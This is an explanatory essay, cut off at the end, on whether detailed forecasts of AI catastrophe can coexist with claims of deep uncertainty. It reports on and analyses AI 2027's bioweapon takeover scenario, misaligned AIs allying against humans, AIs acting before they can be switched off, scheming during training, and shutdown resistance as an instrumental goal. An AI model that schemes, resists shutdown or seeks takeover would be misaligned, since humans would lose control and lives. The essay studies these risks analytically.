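# Detailed predictions of AI catastrophe under uncertainty: can a threat model be both specific and unsure?

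## The apparent contradiction and the terms it needs

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. Most of these warnings concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, which nobody has built yet. The people who give these warnings often say both that nobody can foresee what such a system will do and that it will lead to a particular kind of disaster, which some of them describe month by month. Critics see a contradiction here, and some object to the claimed uncertainty while others object to the specific predictions.

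Some critics argue that if a superintelligence is unpredictable, nobody can know that it leads to catastrophe. Their usual target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict", but their central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They connect these claims by arguing that very few of the goals an AI might end up with leave room for people. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book from the AI company Mechanize, objects that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about today's systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

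In this argument, the word "unpredictable" covers two unknowns, what an AI would want and what it would do to get it. The phrase Mechanize picked out is about what an AI would want. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares address what it would do under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Their answer begins, "In some respects, but not in every respect."

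Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, state the worry more carefully. To call an AI system safe, they argue, is to predict that its actions will lead to one of a target set of outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. They then argue that no simple method of making that prediction can exist for a very intelligent system. If one did, the system could run the method on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think no intelligent system can do that with certainty, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. If they are right, nobody can predict what will follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

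Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from AGI's unpredictability that it would be inherently unsafe, because they put the burden of proof on whoever calls a system safe. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by the commentator Internet of Bugs, starts from a similar premise but reaches a different conclusion, using road traffic and internet search as examples. Engineers build the roads, cars and data centers but cannot fully predict how the whole system behaves, and nobody expects it to make humans extinct.

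The other complaint is that forecasters who are unsure claim too much when they write a story that specifies months and methods. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story of that kind, with two endings. In the darker one, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story "one of many possible futures" and say they have set themselves an impossible task.

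Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected to these "mixed signals" in the Reboot podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In Huang's view, the authors anchor readers to one very specific line through the future and then excuse themselves by saying their error margins are wide. If the margins are that wide, Huang asked, why not draw a completely different line?

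Forecasters who drop the detail to satisfy Huang will meet other readers who want it. The columnist Ross Douthat observes that when people try to restrain a technology, they generally have a good idea of what kind of apocalypse they want to prevent. The nuclear test ban treaties came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Douthat allows that uncertainty might make superintelligence more frightening, but he finds it hard to imagine anyone persuading the public in 1993 to regulate TikTok in advance.

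The two complaints do share a suspicion that the forecaster can never be proved wrong. Mechanize argues that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims to fit new evidence or made those claims vague enough to fit anything. Huang's interviewer on Reboot similarly expects that if an event that AI 2027 puts in November 2025 failed to happen, its team would reply that the general trend still held.

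### Threat models, scenarios and p(doom)

A **threat model** is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. The term is common in computer security, but a household can have a threat model too, such as a burglar getting in through a back window while the owners are away. A **scenario** is one specific sequence of events that a threat model allows. For example, while the owners are away on the second Saturday in August, a man breaks the back kitchen window at 2 a.m. and steals a laptop. If he breaks in the same way on Sunday instead and takes jewelry, the scenario was wrong but the threat model was right, whereas if a nephew lets himself in with a key and steals the laptop, both were wrong.

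The darker ending of AI 2027 is a scenario, and the threat model behind it is **misaligned AI**, an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and would not accept. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm and the AI may be working as designed. It also covers systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which arise from AI's role in society without any single actor intending them.

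Misalignment and misuse are separate threat models, even when the weapon is the same. Misuse includes a terrorist group designing a virus with a chatbot's help, while misalignment includes an AI releasing a virus for its own purposes. A company that gets its chatbot to refuse the terrorists has made some progress on misuse but may have made none on misalignment.

**P(doom)** is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and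 severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording should cover a future in which humans survive as powerless dependents of their machines, which "extinction" alone would not.

The shorthand p(doom) also specifies no deadline or condition. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Someone could think that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and still have a fairly low p(doom), because they think governments will probably stop anyone from building one.

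### Whether, how, when and how bad

A forecaster can be sure or unsure about at least four things: whether a disaster will happen, how it will happen, when it will happen and how bad it will be. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that disaster will follow if anyone builds superintelligence, and nearly certain how bad it will be. They say they know much less about how it will happen, and their central claim doesn't include a date.

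The title of AI 2027 has misled people about timing. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. At the time of publication, 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The mode and the median can easily differ. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, gives every other year less, and spreads most of the remaining probability over the 2030s and 2040s, then 2027 is the most likely year even though the forecaster sees an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

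Critics can also address only some of these questions. In September 2026 the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with an essay, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, in which he agreed that AI carries many real risks. Read literally, the title rejects only the date and is compatible with extinction in 2060. But Marcus also writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", so he probably doubts more than the date.

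Grey and Segerie distinguish two levels of severity. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, across a wide area, and humanity can still recover. They call it existential when humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. On this scale, the Black Death and the 1918 flu were catastrophes. An AI-designed pandemic of similar size would also be a catastrophe, but by most definitions it would not count toward p(doom).

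### Being specific and being sure

The complaint about AI 2027 runs together two properties of a claim. Specificity is how much the claim rules out. Confidence is how probable the speaker thinks it is. Any mixture of the two is possible:

- A tide table that puts high water at 6:42 tomorrow morning is specific, and sailors rely on it.
- A soccer fan who guesses that the match will end 3–1 is also specific, and wouldn't bet the rent on it.
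- "It will rain in London at some point next year" rules out almost nothing, and everyone is sure of it.
- "Somebody on our street might move away this year, hard to say" rules out very little, and the speaker isn't sure even of that.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offer their months and methods roughly as a best guess about one course of events among many. Huang objects that the research supplements and forecasting credentials make the guess look like a confident forecast.

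A single claim can also be specific in one respect and vague in another. "Everyone dies" is specific about how bad the outcome is, since it rules out every future with a survivor, but it leaves open how and when people die. So asking whether a warning is "too specific" isn't very informative without asking what it is specific about.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Confidence is easiest to state as a number when people agree on where the number comes from. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and the casino and the gambler both accept that each comes up one time in 37. A car insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash, but it has enough records of past drivers to estimate how many will. This is ordinary risk, where people know what can happen and roughly how often it does.

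**Deep uncertainty** exists when people cannot agree on which events are possible, on the model that links them, or on their probabilities. Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem to fit this description. The estimates of p(doom), the probability of such a catastrophe, that Axios collected in September 2026 varied widely. AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said between 10% and 20%, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

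People who expect a misaligned superintelligence and people who doubt that anyone can build one disagree about more than probabilities. They use different causal models, and they don't share a list of possible events, because a new kind of agent might do things that nobody has thought to list. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a long public dispute with Alexander in the fall of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed Alexander's figure as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*).

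### The rules for "and" and "or"

People who disagree about every probability must still follow the same rules for combining them. Two of these rules matter most in arguments about scenarios, and a commuter's morning illustrates both.

The **conjunction rule** is that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. The formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a signal fault occurs on 10% of mornings, and the commuter misses a connection on 60% of those mornings. The probability of both a signal fault and a missed connection is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%. Because the second factor can't exceed 1, adding a second event to a prediction can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

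The rule for "A or B" is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Now suppose the railway is short of drivers on 20% of mornings and has both problems on 2%. The chance of at least one of them is 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.28, or 28%. We subtract 0.02 because the mornings with both problems would otherwise count twice. The result can never be smaller than the larger of the two probabilities, here 20%.

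A scenario joins its events with "and", so it comes true exactly as written only if all of them happen. For the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an oversight committee has to vote 6–4 to keep using a suspect AI, the American and Chinese systems have to strike a secret bargain, and biological weapons have to be used in mid-2030. Adding a detail can't make the whole story more likely. The broader claim that AI kills everyone, one way or another, joins this story and every other route to the same end with "or", so including another route can't make the claim less likely. These rules don't determine the starting probabilities, which are what Yampolskiy, Hinton and LeCun disagree about.

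## Predicting an outcome without predicting the steps

An **outcome prediction** is a claim about where events will end, while a **path prediction** is about the steps, dates or methods that lead there. People often predict an outcome with almost no idea of the path. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a traveler whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each intersection, the traveler doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, right or go straight, but is confident that they will reach the airport. The traveler would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and had to take a different route.

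Yudkowsky and Soares defend their book's central claim in this way. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect the same of AIs that steer events in the real world. As such an AI gets smarter, they expect its actions to become harder to predict, even as it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

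This reasoning works very well for chess. How well it works for AI depends on how much a conflict between AI and people would resemble a chess game.

### Vinge's Principle

**Vinge's Principle** is the claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had trouble writing about minds greater than any human's. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Hardly anyone can play that well, so hardly anyone can predict its moves. Even its programmers couldn't, because they had to give up the ability to foresee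 its moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

The condition about perfect play matters in a game like tic-tac-toe. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can already play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them, and its moves would not be surprising.

A commenter on the Arbital entry asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. A person could in theory, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. That person would also be running Deep Blue's program, and the principle covers only predictions that people make without a machine's help.

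Someone who accepts Vinge's Principle can still be very sure who will win. **Vingean uncertainty** means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the result it will reach. As a chess program improves, its opponents become less able to guess its next move but more confident that it will win.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment with an imaginary player called RandomBlue helps explain how someone can know so little about the moves and so much about the result, even though the moves produce the result.

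White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A spectator who knows only the rules might give each of them a probability of 5%. This forecast is crude but well calibrated. White will play exactly one of the 20 moves, so events the spectator rates at 5% happen 5% of the time. RandomBlue picks its move by drawing at random from the spectator's forecast. On the first turn this is like rolling a 20-sided die, and on later turns it picks among the legal moves with equal probability.

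The spectator now makes the same forecast of both players' next moves, giving each option a 5% chance. But if each plays a grandmaster, the spectator should expect Deep Blue to do very well and RandomBlue to lose badly.

A better forecaster would produce a better RandomBlue, but it would still play worse than Deep Blue. Suppose a strong club player makes the forecasts and, on each turn, assigns a total probability of 2% to moves that would lose the game. Deep Blue almost never plays such a move. RandomBlue plays one 2% of the time, so over 40 moves it has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) of playing at least one.

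A combination lock is a simpler example. Suppose it has four dials with ten digits each, and you don't know the code. The owner enters four digits, and later a thief enters four digits at random. You would make the same forecast for both entries, giving each digit on each dial a 10% chance and each complete sequence one chance in 10,000. Yet you are almost certain that the owner will open the lock, and you give the thief one chance in 10,000, because the owner's digits depend on the code and the thief's don't. Similarly, Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good, while RandomBlue's depend only on the spectator's guesses.

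In the lock example, you are missing an ordinary fact. The chess spectator knows all the rules, which settle which moves win, but lacks **logical omniscience**, the ability to know everything that follows from what one already knows. A logically omniscient spectator could see every possible continuation of the game and would find nothing odd about Deep Blue, because beliefs about its moves would fully determine beliefs about the result. Neither real spectators nor Stockfish can trace that many games. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a better player as one who knows more truths about the possible games.

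A spectator who sees Deep Blue give away its queen for no visible reason should therefore suspect a trap and become more confident that Deep Blue will win. If RandomBlue does the same, the die has probably landed on a terrible move.

### From a skill gap to a probability

Chess players have a formula for turning a difference in skill into an expected result. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

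E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The formula doesn't contain any moves. It gives the same 0.99 whether the stronger player likes to attack or to defend, and whether the game lasts 20 moves or 90.

According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish is rated about 3700, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. With that 818-point gap, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, almost certainly from two draws, because top players draw so often.

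The formula also helps with a puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*. Yudkowsky believes that Kasparov is better at chess than another grandmaster, Mr. G, but he isn't good enough to tell their moves apart and would forecast the same moves for both in any position. He explains that believing Kasparov is better means putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. That covers a vast number of positions, but the claim is testable because Mr. G might win.

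Elo ratings, however, are calculated from game results. The 0.99 is trustworthy because people and programs have played an enormous number of chess games under the same rules. We have no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence from which to calculate D, so anyone who claims the gap is large has to argue for it another way.

### Proofs that smarter systems are unpredictable

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's Principle into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions such a system will take, even if they know its final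 goals.

The argument depends on the words "precisely and consistently". A weak player can often predict a grandmaster's next move without being as good as one, for example when only one move gets a captured piece back. So the argument rules out predicting everything the system does, but not predicting much of it. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random forecasts remain possible. The paper also notes that people can usually predict how an ordinary physical process will turn out without following its atoms.

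Yampolskiy relates this result to others in computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can predict in full detail using a shortcut. They found that forecasters can predict the large-scale behavior of some of these processes by ignoring the small details.

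Some thinkers quoted in the paper are confident about a lot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to start colonizing space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests starting with what the laws of physics rule out.

Yampolskiy also put p(doom) at 99.99%. The two views are consistent because the proof concerns a superintelligence's actions, while the 99.99% concerns an outcome. But the proof can't support the 99.99%, because the actions of a superintelligence that wanted only to cure diseases would be equally hard to foresee. Yampolskiy's paper concludes that nobody can make AI 100% safe, which is a much weaker claim than that disaster is nearly certain.

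Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about a system that foresees the result of its own deliberation goes further than this proof because it also applies to outcomes. But a chess program could learn from a rating list that it will probably beat Carlsen and still have to work out every move. Their argument seems to rule out, at most, simple methods that give certainty, and a warning about AI doesn't have to be certain.

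### Outcomes that are predictable without a planner

Many outcomes are easy to predict even though nobody is aiming at them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is 2^−60, which is less than one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict the stable mixture in which a reaction will end, even when the short-lived substances formed along the way are hard to observe.

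Commenters raised both examples in 2024 under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI. They were replying to the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who had called it a "cop-out" to say that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett agreed that this is sometimes true. Chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium, but he had yet to see a compelling reason to expect a particular end state after AGI, however people develop it. The distant future isn't usually easier to forecast, either, and weather, for example, is harder to predict ten days ahead than three.

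Another commenter in that thread compared MIRI's position to climate science, which makes reasonable predictions for 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Barnett replied that this comparison contrasts an average with a single event, not a distant date with a near one. There is a separate dispute, about testing, over whether someone who predicts a distant outcome should also be able to predict signs of it along the way.

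One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised pinball as a similar case. The reader wrote that we can't calculate the ball's path off the bumpers but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" A good way to tell gravity from intelligence is to add an obstacle. A pinball comes to rest against whatever blocks the hole, but a friend driving to the airport goes around a closed road and still gets there. Another reader pointed out that water doesn't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

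A thermostat is an intermediate case. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Like the driver, the thermostat reaches the same result by different actions, but its mechanism is simple.

These outcome predictions are all good, but for different reasons. The atom follows a known law of decay, and the thermostat controls a heater powerful enough for the room. The prediction about the friend driving depends on what the friend wants, how well they plan and whether they know the city. Predictions about a superintelligence are mostly like the one about the friend, so examples from physics do little to support them.

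### Does the chess analogy fit AI?

To infer the result from a difference in skill, a forecaster needs four things:

- The stronger side has a known aim.
- It is much more skilled in the domain that matters.
- The contest has definite sides and a definite way to win.
- The stronger side can steer the world it acts in.

A chess game against Stockfish is zero-sum, which means that one side can gain only what the other loses. It has just two sides, Stockfish plays to win, and the rules define winning. Barnett thinks that the argument about AI is "dramatically underspecified", and asked why creating AGI would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, and why there would be just two sides, with all the humans on one and all the AIs on the other. Barnett also asked whether the AI wants to win, whether it is even an agent, and what winning means.

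The most basic of these questions is whether the AI would have winning as a goal. Stockfish's programmers built it to win at chess, but nobody sets out to build an AI that defeats humanity. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from systems that pursue their own strategies over years. In 2022 they expected the short-term systems to provide the vast majority of AI's power and to have no long-term goal such as taking over the world.

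A defender can answer that the AI doesn't need to see people as opponents. It only needs a lasting aim that people might interfere with, and people may well build systems with lasting aims because such systems are useful. The chess comparison doesn't show how anyone could know what those aims would be. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* leaves motives aside. It starts from the premise that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers who would win the conflict.

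#### How large is the gap, and in what?

In handicap chess, the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. An amateur with a rating of about 1100 played ten games against Stockfish 14 with its queen removed, and won nine. With equal pieces, such a player would score less than one point in a million games, according to the Elo formula. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, the same amateur won about one game in 50. So a big enough advantage in resources can make up for a very large gap in skill. Against an AI, humanity would start with the armies, the power stations and the data centers, and that advantage might be equivalent to several queens.

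But Stockfish isn't designed to play from behind, and programs designed for it do much better. Another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, has versions that specialize in handicap games. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) reports results for a version that starts without its queen, from fast games on the chess site Lichess. It broke even against players rated 2767 when it had the white pieces and 2607 when it had the black pieces. The amateur who beat Stockfish had a Lichess rating of about 1200 in fast games.

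Other handicaps have given similar results. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, measured against a top engine's choices. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a version that gives up its queen for only a knight. In fast games, strong grandmasters can beat it, but typical grandmasters can't. Wins against it took more than 70 moves on average. It would probably do noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

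These experiments support both sides to some extent. Extra material can beat skill, but how much it takes depends on how well the weaker player can use it, how much time is available, and whether the stronger player has practiced winning from behind. Researchers have measured these factors for chess, but not for a conflict with a superintelligence.

It's also unclear whose skill to compare. Barak and Edelman argue that people would use AI tools of their own, so an AI wouldn't be competing against unaided humans. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt the fully automated firm would have a decisive advantage, because they think superior intelligence helps much more with engineering than with long-term strategy.

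A system can have weaknesses and still win almost every time. Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions in which one side has extra pieces but no way to use them. It rates such a position as a win until its search reaches the point where the drawing rule applies, even though a beginner can see that the game is a draw. These positions are rare, and Stockfish still beats everyone. Pointing out an AI's weaknesses therefore isn't enough to show that it would lose.

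#### What kind of contest?

Chess is zero-sum, but most dealings between people aren't, and dealings with AI might not be either. Very unequal parties can sometimes both benefit from living together. *What Would Power-Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do?* gives the example of our gut bacteria, which help us digest food while we house them, although we are vastly more intelligent than they are.

The best reply to this objection is that conflict can follow even though the game isn't zero-sum. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, uses game theory to argue that humans and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither attacks and 1 point if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both attack and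 get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

That answers Barnett, but it also makes the outcome less certain than that of a game against Stockfish. People might be able to change the payoffs of a conflict with AI in a way that chess players can't change the value of a win, for instance by passing laws that make cooperation more rewarding, which is why the article calls for new legal foundations.

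*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that there would be only two sides, AIs and humans, because AIs with different aims would still do better, collectively, by conspiring against humanity. Human supervisors might prevent them from making an explicit deal, but if each AI understood how the others reasoned, each could act as though they had made one. This is possible, but other alliances seem possible too. For example, an AI that expected to do badly in a deal with stronger AIs might prefer to report them to the humans.

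The meaning of "winning" matters most for the claim that everyone dies. In chess the rules define a win, and the loser is unharmed. An AI might win by getting more resources than people have, by taking control of the world, or by killing everyone, and these are very different outcomes for the losers. One commenter under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* thought that if AIs took over, the chance of literally everyone dying was below 50%, but there was a substantial chance of at least a billion people dying. Some people might survive if an AI cared about them just enough to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on them. A commenter from MIRI replied that the institute wouldn't be comfortable saying AI will kill everyone if its staff thought a few people were likely to be left alive.

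Others in that discussion thought the distinction hardly mattered, because a future with a few survivors would be about as horrifying. They have a point under most definitions of p(doom), which also include a permanent loss of control. But an AI's superior skill would at most let us predict that it achieves its goals, and whether people survive depends on what those goals are.

### Chaos and the limits of steering

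The last condition is that the stronger side can steer the world it acts in. One reason to think a superintelligence could do so is that it would have options nobody has thought of. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent **cognitively uncontainable** in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but not in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

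An agent's steps are even harder to predict when it knows facts that people don't. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But they wouldn't have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. If a superintelligence similarly knew things we don't, it could defeat us even if we blocked every route we could think of.

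This supports the outcome prediction but also makes it harder to check, because people can't examine a route they can't imagine. Some limits also apply to every agent, however smart. For example, we know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

Chaos is another such limit. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so that reliable forecasts soon become impossible. AI Impacts, a research group, worked through the example of a pinball bouncing among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Suppose the ball's path misses the center of a disk by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ and R is the disk's radius, and its direction changes by 2θ. A small uncertainty db in the ball's position is therefore an uncertainty dθ = db/(R cos θ) in the angle, and twice that in the direction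 of the rebound. After the ball has traveled the distance L to the next disk, the uncertainty in its position is at least

2L dθ = (2L/R) × db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) × db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10^−10 meters, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is 5^12 times larger, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

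More intelligence would hardly help. If someone knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimeter, their forecast would fail at the fourth bounce. If they knew it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, they could predict only eight more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to weather, where detailed simulations become useless after about ten days. They point out that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, as with climate. But in some systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

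Chaos prevents both people and a superintelligence from predicting a long path in detail. It is much less of an obstacle to predicting the outcome if the AI can correct its course as it goes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C although the weather outside is chaotic. Professional pinball players can't predict a ball's path among the bumpers, so they keep it away from them by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps that send it back. An AI with time to watch what happens and adjust could do something similar without knowing its route in advance.

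The outcome is much less certain if the AI has only one chance. An AI that people can still switch off might have to succeed before they notice, with a plan that depends on how particular people react. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behavior inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods. Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that the real world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term strategies to work. This unpredictability reduces the advantage of skill. If it effectively shrank an 800-point Elo gap to 100 points, the stronger side's expected score would fall from 0.99 to 0.64.

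## From unpredictable goals to a predicted harm

Vingean uncertainty lets us predict that a superintelligence will get what it wants, but not that people will suffer for it. The argument that they probably would suffer, whatever it wants, goes roughly like this:

1. Training doesn't fix an AI's goals in a predictable way.
2. Very few possible goals are safe for people when a very powerful AI pursues them.
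3. Almost all the other goals give the AI reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown.
4. So a very powerful AI will probably harm people, even though nobody knows its goal.

Two ideas from Bostrom support these premises. The **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). If that's right, an AI wouldn't become kind just by becoming smart. **Instrumental convergence** is the claim that very different final goals are served by the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips could both use more computers, and neither could keep pursuing its goal if someone switched it off.

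### Counting the goals

Premise 2 concerns how many goals are safe, while the conclusion concerns how likely a safe goal is. If an AI could end up with any of N goals, all equally likely, and S of them are safe, then

P(safe) = S/N.

If there are 1,000 possible goals, three of them safe, and all are equally likely, the chance of a safe goal is 0.3%. If training instead makes each safe goal 1,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance becomes 3,000/(3,000 + 997), or about 75%. So we can infer very little from the count until we know how training weights the goals, which is why premise 1 matters so much.

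Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the counting step to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky asked readers to consider every mind that a trillion bits could describe. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because working proteins are such a tiny fraction of possible ones. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. The proteins we use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. AI companies likewise start from human writing and their previous models.

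Some defenders reply that the orthogonality thesis was meant only to show that a dangerous AI is possible. Gyges accepts this, but points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes further and calls an AI with preferences like ours "vanishingly unlikely". That sounds like a claim about how much of the space of possible AI preferences resembles ours.

Treating the goals as equally likely is also a problem, because the probabilities then depend on how we divide the possibilities. Under the **principle of indifference**, we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. Suppose we know nothing about an AI's main goal. If we divide the possibilities into human welfare and everything else, there is a 50% chance that the AI cares most about human welfare. If we divide them into human welfare, mathematics, its own survival and making paperclips, the chance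 is 25%. Listing every branch of mathematics separately would lower it again, even though we had learned nothing new about the AI.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The question has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord. If we choose its two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from all the points inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

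A commenter under that post replied that goals aren't really like chords, because almost any reasonable way of dividing up the goals gives friendly ones a tiny share unless we build friendliness into the division. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as smart as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution readily produces smart animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that similarly favors "don't kill us". The author still thinks that counting gives some evidence, though less the further the count is from how companies actually train AI, and sees it as a starting point that knowledge about training should mostly replace.

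### Networks that should have failed

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think counting gives no evidence at all. They criticize an argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about **scheming**, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. The argument is that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

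Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. A function that gets all 992 right can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, so almost every such function gets nearly all the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but such networks do learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

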